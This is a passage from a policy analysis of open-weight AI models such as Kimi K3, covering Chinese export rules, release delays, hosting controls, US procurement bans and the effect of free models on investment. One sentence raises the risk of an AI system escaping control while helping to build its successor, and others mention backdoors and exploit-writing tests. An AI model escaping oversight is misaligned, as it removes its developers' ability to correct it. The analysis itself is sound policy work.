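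What happens to a model on the restricted list depends on how it leaves China. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the Commerce Ministry's explanation:

| What the Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, a website or an app | Outside the rules |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the rules |
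| Installs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Installs it elsewhere abroad | Needs a licence, apart from small versions that run on a user's device |

The ministry describes the automatic licence with a phrase that means roughly "declare it and export it". The draft would add the largest models to the restricted list but makes publication one of the easiest ways off it, which is why early readings conflicted. Rumours spread in the markets and among foreign policy researchers that China was ending AI exports. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, described a potential shift away from open models. Like the American rule of January 2025, the draft is stricter about giving weights to one foreign customer than about publishing them for everyone.

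The consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final catalogue takes effect, exporters have to register before they transfer or license any listed technology abroad. This also applies to exports already under way. The form has a question about who will receive the technology, although anyone may download an open-weight model. The requirement has not stopped releases. Yuyuan Tantian reported a week after the announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases. In November Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which, like K3, presumably has more than 2 trillion parameters.

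The draft is therefore much milder than the options officials discussed in July. It could still matter a good deal, because a developer that has to declare each release gives the ministry advance notice, and officials could later replace the automatic licence with a real review. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's promise to keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops. Some Chinese scholars already want stricter rules. At a round table held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed simple registration for basic models, security assessment and export controls for frontier models, and, in principle, a ban on open release of technology central to national security.

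### Thresholds and staged release

Any government that does review releases needs a way to decide which models to stop. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Zhipu helped to write, offer the most detailed one from inside the industry. They ask a developer to consider what the model could do after a well-resourced group had altered it, who might use it, and where people would run it. The developer then weighs these risks against society's ability to withstand the harm. A model that was too dangerous to publish in April could therefore be acceptable in September if software makers had fixed the relevant flaws in between.

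The answer puts the model in one of three zones. The developer releases green-zone models in full and suspends the release of red-zone models. In the yellow zone, the developer can release the model in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or offer the model through a service while deciding whether to release the weights. If new evidence moves a model into the red zone after publication, the framework can recommend only measures for other people to take.

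The scheme does not turn its considerations into a number or a test, so it leaves most of the difficulty to the judgement of a company that has usually just spent heavily on the model. It also matches scrutiny to how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model that beats them gets outside audits and the most intensive tests, and one that trails well behind gets a lighter check. This saves effort, but it assumes that closed models are a safe standard of comparison, when they run with filters and monitoring that a downloaded copy lacks. The Wire China raises the more basic objection that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, so some models will pass that should not.

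Özcan and colleagues propose a similar approach for governments, in which access widens as a developer demonstrates safety. They point out that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Common standards would prevent this only if someone enforced them.

K3 went through something like a staged release. Moonshot published the weights eleven days after it launched the service, one day ahead of schedule. UK AISI and CAISI reported their cyber tests in between, but no rule required Moonshot to wait for their report, read it or respond to it. A staged release helps only if someone can stop it between stages, and eleven days would allow little more than a preliminary test.

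### A safe harbour and a deliberate delay

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes that American companies publish more. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. The institute would give this protection only to companies that release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

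The trade would make pre-release testing a condition of something the companies want, which the voluntary review does not do for open weights. It would reach only companies that asked for the protection. It would affect Moonshot mainly through competition, if customers who now use Chinese models moved to tested American ones. A promise to publish on schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators to pass the model.

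Others want a deliberate delay, so that open-weight models stay some months behind closed ones. Closed developers would then meet any new danger first, while they could still switch the model off. The rule might allow a developer to publish weights once a closed model of similar ability had been on sale for a fixed period. Raschka's figures for the lag at release give an idea of what this would have meant:

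| Open-weight model | Lag at release | Extra wait under a 90-day rule | Extra wait under a 180-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days | None | 50 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | None | 85 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 26 days | 116 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | None | 5 days |

A three-month rule would have changed almost nothing, because competition already causes a delay of about that length. A six-month rule would have delayed K3 until October. But these figures come from a general index, and the relevant gap depends on which danger a rule addresses. K3 was so far behind on cyber tasks that a rule about hacking might not have delayed it at all.

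The rule would also make open developers' release dates depend on their competitors' releases. If Anthropic sold a model only to selected organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview, somebody would have to decide whether that sale started the waiting period. An open developer that invented a new ability might never be allowed to publish it. And a closed developer that kept its best model for internal use would hold everyone else back for as long as it liked, which invites abuse.

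### The objection that caution protects the leaders

Concern about this kind of abuse is part of a broader complaint. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that if open models have to stay behind, everyone who needs the best AI will have to rent it from a handful of companies on terms those companies set, a situation it calls digital feudalism.

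According to the essay, export rules, licences and liability for misuse are easier to satisfy for a company that controls its model and can see who uses it. An open developer can do neither, so the same rule burdens it more. Legislators in California, New York and other states have proposed bills to make frontier developers liable when third parties misuse or modify their models. Many of these bills exempt cheap or small models, so an open developer that improves its model past the threshold suddenly faces liability of unknown size, with no clear way to comply.

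This is a good argument against vague liability. A legal safe harbour could address it by protecting developers who had tested the worst version of their model that others could make, and had published the results. The essay accepts something close to this, as it would let governments require outside evaluations before release, with the findings shared with CAISI or AISI and a written explanation of the decision to publish.

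The essay's case against anything stronger has held up less well. It argues that governments should restrict open models only on evidence of proven risk. When it was published in August 2025, it could still claim that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. By September 2026, an open-weight model was building exploits in tests about as often as a closed model that Anthropic had restricted because of that ability. The tests don't show that the open model has caused harm, but waiting for harm is a poor policy because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

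The danger of entrenching incumbents is still real, and it is a reason to keep the rules narrow. Very few organisations publish models near the frontier, so a requirement to test those models for cyber and biological misuse would cost most of the open ecosystem nothing. Moonshot or Meta would have to spend some money and a few weeks on testing. A rule that kept all open models six months behind the frontier would shift far more business to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its benefit is harder to identify.

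### If only the closed laboratories slow down

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to slow the development of frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. It also asks laboratories to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

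If open developers ignored all this and kept improving at their present rate, and each wait set the closed laboratories back a full 90 days, the first wait would cut a four-month lead to one month and the second would put open models in front. This worst case is probably unrealistic, because the laboratories could still do research with their older models during the wait and so would lose less than 90 days. Followers also depend on the leaders for distillation and for evidence of what works, so they would slow down somewhat too. They might not slow down much at first, because a laboratory that kept selling its new model during the wait would give them time to copy it.

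What the plan would achieve without open developers depends on the danger. The risk that an AI system escapes control while helping to build its successor is greatest at the laboratories with the strongest models, so a delay there would be useful even if nobody else joined in, as long as the others remained behind. Defenders against crime, however, rely on the months between a closed model and its open equivalent, and pacing only the closed laboratories would shorten that period. Criminals would get a given ability later only to the extent that open developers depend on the leaders.

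An American law could bind Amazon, Meta and Anthropic, even when they planned to release a model's weights, but not Moonshot or DeepSeek. Only Beijing could make those two companies wait before a release. Under the October draft, the Commerce Ministry would know when a large release was coming, but as the draft is written, the release would get a license automatically.

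## Which rules can reach hosting and use after publication

Kimi K3 is easy to copy. Its 1.56-terabyte file downloads in about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection. But running the model at a useful speed takes data-centre chips, which are expensive and sit in buildings that a government can find. Most of what the law can still do after publication depends on this difference between copying the model and running it.

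### The hardware K3 needs

To answer quickly, a model needs its weights in the fast memory attached to the chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, or half a byte, they take up

2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes,

which is 1.4 terabytes. The published file is somewhat larger, presumably because Moonshot stores some parts more precisely. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

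Nvidia's B200 chip has 180 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1.44 terabytes. That is slightly more than the calculated size of Kimi K3's weights but less than the size of the actual file, so the model needs a second server. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) put the cost of a cluster for the most capable version at several million dollars.

Few companies would spend that much on machines that stood idle most of the day. A hosting provider can keep them in use by serving many customers, so it can charge each one much less. Kyle Chan told Scientific American that he expected major platforms such as Databricks to offer K3 once the weights were published.

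Someone who wants a private copy can rent chips instead of buying them, so the purchase price overstates the obstacle. At an assumed price of $4 an hour each, sixteen chips would cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. A criminal gang could afford that for a week, but it would need an account with a cloud company, which would have a record of the payment.

Smaller models need much less:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at four bits each | Hardware that could hold them, with some working memory |
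|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | Two servers with eight B200 chips each |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 gigabytes | Two B200 chips |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | One data-centre chip |
| A distilled version of DeepSeek R1 | 32 billion | 16 gigabytes | A high-end gaming graphics card |

K3's size offered protection against hackers for only about a month, until GLM-5.3 was released. Hardware is also improving, and a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has more than 2 terabytes of memory, enough for K3. Users can also keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper but much slower. The delay would be a nuisance for a business with customers waiting, but less so for someone who leaves a model searching for software flaws overnight.

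### Download sites

Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to remove K3, though the order would have to survive any First Amendment challenge. Removal would stop casual downloads and break software that automatically fetches models from the site, but people could still get K3 from a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope or from each other.

The Trump administration has not tried to regulate the hosting and use of open models after publication. Its voluntary framework for reviewing new models states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Someone who spoke to Axios about the framework called restrictions on Chinese models a separate "access and procurement fight".

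### Hosting and cloud companies

A government can require companies that sell access to K3 to check identities, filter requests and close accounts. American officials have considered this since 2025. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes one option, an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models. A host might then have to pay for harm a customer caused with the model.

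Some hosts would respond to liability by taking more care. Others would probably drop the models, since companies that compete to sell access to the same free model may earn too little from it to accept much legal risk. Liability could therefore work as a ban on hosting these models, even if no rule prohibits it.

A customer can get around rules for hosts by renting bare chips and installing the model. The cloud company may not know what runs on its machines, and finding out could mean inspecting work that many customers pay it to keep confidential. The company could still verify its customers' identities. Customers can also avoid the rules by using a host abroad or Moonshot's own service.

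The US government can also act against the developer, but this does not always affect the hosts. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that companies may not supply with American technology without a licence. Zhipu is on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party noted in their joint report. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy chips, but downloading a file Zhipu has published does not supply it with anything. The listing did not stop Zhipu from releasing GLM-5.3, or Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in.

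Financial sanctions are stronger because they generally forbid Americans to do business with a company at all. Their effect on hosts would depend partly on the model's licence. K3's licence requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, so sanctions on Moonshot would probably force them to stop selling K3. Hosts need no such agreement for a model under the MIT licence, and most companies that run a model for their own use don't need one either. Airbnb and DoorDash, which both use Chinese models, had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

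### Chips and data centres abroad

American export controls have limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. They restrict how many customers a Chinese host can serve, but they can hardly prevent anyone from running one copy, which takes sixteen chips, a tiny fraction of what a commercial data centre holds. Companies can also evade the controls by smuggling chips into China or by renting machines in a third country. Preventing such rentals would require data centres around the world to check who their customers are, and their own governments to enforce those checks.

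Khawam thinks export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Large chip orders are a reasonable candidate, because a big host needs thousands of chips and a new supply every few years.

American export controls may also have encouraged open releases. In his post about K3, Dean Ball attributed three quarters of Beijing's tolerance for such releases to strategic blindness about AI's dangers. He attributed the rest partly to a shortage of computing power for serving customers, which would make the open-weight strategy an unintended by-product of the controls, as The Decoder reported. If he is right, the controls contributed to K3's open release. But they also moved much of the hosting to companies in the United States, where American law has more influence over how people use the model.

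### Regulated businesses

Banks, hospitals and power companies answer to regulators who can ask them to justify their choice of suppliers. A bank that ignored a warning about Chinese models could risk far more than it saved by using one. Regulators can therefore discourage the use of a model without banning it, which is how Ball expected the US government to act.

A regulated company may still use a Chinese model through a supplier without knowing it. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A bank whose programmers used Composer 2 before then could have been relying on Moonshot's work even if the bank had banned Moonshot's Kimi models.

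### Government purchasing

The strictest American measure so far applies to the government's own use. On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they already had. The order had been issued months earlier. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives its release date as 24 July, while *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the secretary's letter to 26 June.

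The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That would include a customer service tool built on DeepSeek's weights, but it is less clear whether the phrase covers a model that someone else trained on DeepSeek's answers. Agencies can ask the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, for an exception if removal would interfere with essential work.

The order treats using DeepSeek's app and running its weights on an agency's own machines alike. Most of the risks DHS listed come from DeepSeek's own app and servers, which collect personal information that the Chinese government could demand. An agency that ran the weights on its own machines would avoid those risks. DHS's warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" would still apply, but it is a weaker argument than the one against the app.

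Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to the Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FASCSA orders* (2026) extends such federal bans to the products that contractors use, and a 2020 rule in the Federal Register confirms that an order can also apply to subcontractors. A software company that sells to both the government and the public might find it simpler to remove DeepSeek from every version of its product.

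The order names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, so an agency could switch to Kimi or GLM and still comply. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has proposed a broader law, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all models from foreign adversaries in federal systems. Congress had not passed it when the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) appeared in October.

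### The ban that Washington considered

K3 revived a debate that had started a year earlier. The Commerce Department had drafted rules by summer 2025 to protect American supply chains from Chinese open-source models. In July 2026 the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating whether to go further. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times, lists as options sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese developers, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. After technology companies objected loudly, the administration backed off for the time being and turned to promoting American models instead.

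People close to the talks disagreed about how close a ban had been. One source told Axios (*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026) that the real policy was "slower and more durable" and would consist of procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List, and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models. Another described a campaign to highlight possible backdoors, which are hidden ways to misuse or take control of a system.

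By 24 July the White House was defending open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government act against particular Chinese companies without restricting all open models. The distinction is sensible for dealing with theft but less useful for dealing with danger, since a model that can write exploits is just as dangerous whether or not its developer copied another model.

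In September the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about this. SecureWorld noted in *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the agencies presented the government's knowledge as an inference and gave no direct evidence that the state had directed the copying.

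The agencies' main advice was for American AI developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and quietly give worse answers to customers they suspect of distillation. This might slow the development of the next Kimi model, but it doesn't affect existing copies of the current one.

### The House report

The two House committees' report of November 2026 gives the most detailed public account of how American companies use Chinese models. The inquiry began in April with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), and later expanded to include DoorDash. The committees called the three companies illustrative, so these cases do not show how common such use is.

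Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on machines in the United States. One system includes an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had authorised 25 Chinese model families for more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. The committees also found that, over the previous year, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models. Bot Mutiny mentions no allegation that the three companies broke the law.

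The committees compared the situation to the spread of cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks AI models may be even harder to deal with, because anyone can rename them, adapt them and build them into other products.

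The comparison with Huawei equipment holds better for finding the models than for removing them. A model is harder to identify than a radio mast because it can be renamed, but replacing a mast takes workers and new equipment. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses of a Chinese model to another model almost immediately, but that replacing one inside a larger system could take up to six months. That is a real burden for a company, but a much smaller one than replacing Huawei equipment.

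*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes some of the report's 12 recommendations, including systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials", roughly a list of the components in a product that uses AI. Cursor's customers might have learned about Moonshot from such a list, if Anysphere had filled it in honestly. The committees also want the United States to build a better open-weight alternative. The highest-ranked American model came tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

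The report's proposed bans would cover federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. Airbnb could keep using Qwen for its ordinary customers. Congress or the agencies would have to act for the bans to take effect.

### How Ball's prediction has held up

Ball predicted on 17 July that the administration would rely on official warnings and that a few agency bulletins would scare regulated companies away from Chinese models. His prediction that there would be no general ban still held in early December 2026. Three days after Ball's prediction, Axios' source described a similar approach, but one that included purchasing rules and threats as well as warnings. The DeepSeek order is stronger than a bulletin, but it binds only agencies and their contractors.

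The warnings have been a poor test of his prediction. The best-known one, the September advisory, is mainly guidance for American developers on protecting their models from copying. In *Joint Advisory* (2026), WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, told its members that the matter was outside their usual concerns because the recommended measures were for AI developers. It suggested that they ask their AI suppliers how those suppliers detect account abuse. A water company that followed this advice would have no particular reason to stop using Kimi. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation closer to what Ball had in mind, which would publicise the risks of Chinese models and promote American ones.

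The House report also cannot show whether Ball's prediction is right. It shows that the technology companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere kept using Chinese models through months of public suspicion, but Ball's prediction was about regulated companies, and these three are not supervised as a bank is. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who welcomed the report, told Smalley that he expects even utilities to "ignore security and safety issues" when a model costs less. A survey of banks and utilities before and after a clear warning would be much better evidence than either man's forecast.

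Warnings should work better when a company has an alternative. Amazon's Ergo gives cautious American companies a stronger domestic one than they had in July.

### Arguments over a ban

A "ban" on open-weight models could mean several different measures, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban on possession would be nearly impossible to enforce because companies can download the weights and run them privately, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says of an outright ban. A ban on commercial hosting would be much easier to enforce.

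Critics also object that criminals would ignore a ban that honest people obey. A ban on using Chinese models would have denied Hugging Face the help it got from GLM-5.2 after the July break-in, while leaving the same model available to any criminal with a copy. This is a strong objection to banning use, but a weaker one to requiring hosts to check identities and keep logs. Many criminals use hosted services and would have to find another way to run a large model, while verified defenders could still get access.

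A ban on hosting might also push companies towards less careful hosts. Airbnb's arrangement keeps its customers' messages on American machines, which avoids the main risk that DHS found in DeepSeek's own service. If American hosts had to drop Chinese models, a startup that could not afford closed models might send its data to a small foreign host or directly to China. Some companies would pay more for an American model, but the startups that depend most on low prices would be the most likely to switch to hosts abroad.

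Some people also suspect that security rules mainly protect American companies from competition. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported in July that lobbyists wanted Washington to treat open models as a security threat rather than viable competition. David Sacks, in the post that Axios quoted, called the leading closed laboratories "already a duopoly" in revenue from AI models. OpenAI would probably gain customers if Chinese models disappeared from American hosts. But its president, Greg Brockman, said in Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that he did not support a ban, and other AI leaders opposed one too.

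A rule's wording is better evidence of its purpose than its supporters' motives are. A rule meant to prevent hacking should apply to any model that can do it, including one from Meta or Amazon. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* takes this approach and would make access to the American market depend on safety tests that continue after release. A rule against Chinese models alone is easier to defend when the concern is espionage or dependence on a rival state. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for combining tests and common standards with restrictions on Chinese models.

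Distillation is a poor reason to restrict users of open-weight models. Stout observes that Washington's strongest trade and sanctions measures responded to chip smuggling and fraudulent access to American models, not to open weights themselves. Penalties for Moonshot might discourage it from copying Claude again, but making Airbnb stop using Qwen would not compensate Anthropic.

### In what sense open weights are ungovernable

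Whether Ball's word fits depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm. Some harms grow with total use, such as US dependence on Chinese developers or leaks of customer data from companies' badly run services. Hosts, supervisors and government buyers can reduce these harms considerably even if a tenth of users escape the rules. Open-weight models are therefore governable where these harms are concerned, and the DeepSeek order already governs a small part of their use.

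Rules that reach nine users in ten may do little to prevent harms that one determined group can cause, because the people most likely to cause such harms are also the most likely to be in the remaining tenth. They will keep private copies, rent machines under false names, or choose a host that does not check its customers. Governments can still prosecute them, but often only after the crime, so it is fair to call this kind of use "effectively ungovernable."

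How much use falls into the second category depends on the size of the model. A group that wants to run K3 privately at full speed needs two large servers, and renting them creates records. With GLM-5.3, it needs about two chips, which it could keep in an office.

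## How free models could reduce investment in computing power

An open-weight model that fits on two chips is hard to police, and it also competes with the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Both companies spend large sums training a new model before it earns anything. Dean Ball's second claim is that open-weight models "deter further AI capex" when customers can get something nearly as good from a host that didn't pay to train it.

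### From a free model to a smaller budget

Publishing a model's weights affects prices first. Any company with enough chips can sell access to a model like Kimi K3, although the largest hosts need an agreement with its developer, Moonshot. The hosts compete, so the price falls towards the cost of running the model. A closed developer with a better model can still charge more, but only as much extra as customers think the improvement is worth.

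When competition from free models forces a closed developer to cut its prices, its profits fall faster than its prices because its computing bill stays the same. If it charges $10 for a job that costs $4 to run and has to cut the price to $7, the price falls by 30% but the profit halves, from $6 to $3. The developer has to pay for training out of that profit.

A developer also has little time to recover the cost of a model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales of model versions on the marketplace OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026. The typical frontier version lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. They estimate that if 60% of revenue is left after running costs, a version must reach an annual rate of revenue of roughly three times its development cost within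 a month of launch to pay for itself. This supports Ball's June 2026 claim that AI companies recover their costs in the few months after a release. But OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most, so sales to large businesses probably hold up longer. A developer also carries much of what it learned into its next model, so a version that loses money can still be worth making.

Lower profits leave AI laboratories less to reinvest. The laboratories also raise money from investors, who care about profits many years away. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that free models reduce what investors expect closed laboratories to be worth in the long run, which makes it harder for those laboratories to raise money. They then fund fewer or smaller training runs and need fewer chips and data centres. Lambert expected this to delay the most powerful models, but he still expected OpenAI and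 Anthropic to rank among the world's most valuable companies.

### How investors reacted to K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares market prices around the releases of R1 and K3. Nvidia's share price fell 17.0% after R1 and 4.6% after K3. The fall after R1 fits a different argument from Ball's, because investors had concluded that training a good model took fewer chips than they had assumed. Moonshot made no such claim about K3, and investors learned mainly that there was one more credible supplier.

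OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public, but traders could bet on their future share prices through contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges. In the K3 window, the OpenAI contract fell 5.0% and the Anthropic contract fell 1.8%. These contracts are lightly traded, and during the same days companies reported earnings, chip shares fell more broadly, and fighting between the United States and Iran resumed. Taboga therefore doesn't treat the changes as effects of K3.

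Even if K3 caused all of the fall, it would have made little difference to fundraising. A company worth $500 billion can raise $10 billion by selling 2% of itself. If it loses 5% of its value, it has to sell about 2.1% to raise the same amount. The laboratories' valuations would have to fall much further before financing became a serious obstacle.

Other Chinese developers had the largest losses in the comparison. Zhipu lost 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish strong models but have other large businesses, barely moved. Taboga takes this as a sign that a free model does the most damage to companies that sell a similar product and little else.

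K3 was also a weak test of the argument because it wasn't especially cheap. R1 launched at $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $60 for its reasoning model o1-preview. K3 cost $15, against $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. It used a lot of tokens, so running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on it cost only 29% less than on Sol. These were Moonshot's own prices from before the weights came out, and a price driven down by competition among hosts would have been a better test.

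### Taylor's model

In May 2024 Jessica Taylor, who writes online as jessicata, proposed a simple model in which open AI models slow the AI race. People who worry about such a race often assume that open models make it worse, because closed developers have to work faster to stay ahead.

Let *f*(*x*) be what a model is worth to a customer per day if its developer spent *x* on training it. The best open model cost *x* to train and is free to use. One company sells a closed model that cost more, *y*. A customer who can have the open model for nothing will pay at most *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) for the closed one, which is the extra value it provides. With *n* identical customers over *m* days, the company earns

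*n* × *m* × (*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)).

A better open model always reduces this amount. But a company deciding whether to train a still better model, at cost *z*, compares what it would earn with and without the upgrade. The difference is *n* × *m* × (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)), which doesn't depend on the open model. As long as the open model stays behind the product the company already sells, it reduces revenue from the old and new models by the same amount, so the company earns less overall but gains just as much from upgrading.

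This changes if the open model overtakes the existing product. Suppose that after *k* days someone publishes an open model with training cost *x*′, which is better than the current closed model but worse than the planned one. The upgrade now adds

*n* × [*k* × (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)) + (*m* − *k*) × (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*′))].

In the later period, the company earns money only from the new model's lead over the improved open model, and that lead is smaller than the new model's lead over the old closed model.

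Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. The open model is worth $10 a day to each customer, the current closed model $14 and the planned one $20. Over a year, revenue per customer comes to:

| What happens to the open model | Keep the current model | Upgrade now | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $10 | $1,460 | $3,650 | $2,190 |
| Reaches $13 after day 180 | $905 | $3,095 | $2,190 |
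| Reaches $18 after day 180 | $720 | $2,170 | $1,450 |

With a million customers, a $1.8 billion upgrade is profitable in the first two cases because it brings in an extra $2.19 billion. In the last case it brings in only $1.45 billion, so the company is better off not training the new model.

If the $18 open model is released on day *k*, the upgrade adds 730 + 4*k* dollars per customer, which passes $1,800 at about day 268. The upgrade therefore pays for itself only if the open model takes almost nine months or longer to arrive. Most estimates of the capability gap in 2026 are shorter than that, so the example's timing is realistic, though its dollar figures are not.

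Lambert's point about reinvestment matters most in the case where the open model reaches $13. The upgrade is just as attractive, but the company that has to pay for it earns $905 per customer from its current model instead of $1,460. This makes no difference if investors will lend against the new model's future revenue, but if they hesitate, the company may lack the money to upgrade.

A newcomer with no model to sell is in a worse position than the incumbent. It has no existing revenue, so its reward is all the revenue from the new model, which the arrival of the $18 open model cuts from $3,650 to $2,170 per customer. If the new model cost $2.5 billion, a newcomer who could win all one million customers would enter before the open model arrived but not after. Free models may therefore deter new closed laboratories before they deter OpenAI.

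### When competition makes upgrading more attractive

This result assumes that the open model holds down the price of the new closed model as well as the old one. Suppose instead that the new model can do work no open model can do, such as running a long project without supervision, and earns $10 a day per customer whatever the open model is worth. If the open model still overtakes the current closed one after day 180, the company earns $720 per customer by keeping its current model or $3,650 by upgrading. The gain from upgrading is then $2,930, compared with $2,190 if the open model had not improved.

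A company that earns well from its existing product has less reason to replace it. Competition from free models has raised the incentive to do so by destroying that profit.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) built a general theory on this comparison in *Competition and Innovation*. In their theory, a firm's incentive to innovate depends on the difference between its profit after innovating and its profit before. Competition reduces both. When rivals are closely matched, it reduces the profit from not innovating more, so firms innovate to escape it. A firm that is already far behind has little profit to lose, so competition mainly reduces what it would gain by catching up, and the firm invests less.

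The theory predicts that innovation first rises with competition and then falls, in an upside-down U. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in data on 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were, and innovation by its patents, giving more weight to those that later patents often cited. Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, so they used changes in competition that came from outside the industry, through privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings, and found the same pattern.

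Later work gives this idea mixed support. Griffith and Van Reenen survey the literature that grew out of it in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. *A Nobel for thinking about long-term growth*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, notes that some studies fail to find the upside-down U. The post also says it is easy to see today's AI spending as a "neck and neck" race. That description fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than it fits a weaker closed developer that K3 has just passed. If the theory holds, open weights might push the two leaders to invest more and cause companies further behind to give up.

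But suppose, in the example, that open models eventually learn to do the new work too and its price then drops to nothing. The open model's progress then raises the incentive to upgrade only if the closed model is the only one that can do the work for more than 291 days, or about nine and a half months. That is longer than most of the gaps evaluators have measured. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits five months after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could. With gaps like these, upgrading to escape competition from open models would be worthwhile only if the new work had a higher price or a much larger market.

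### Models built for the AI market

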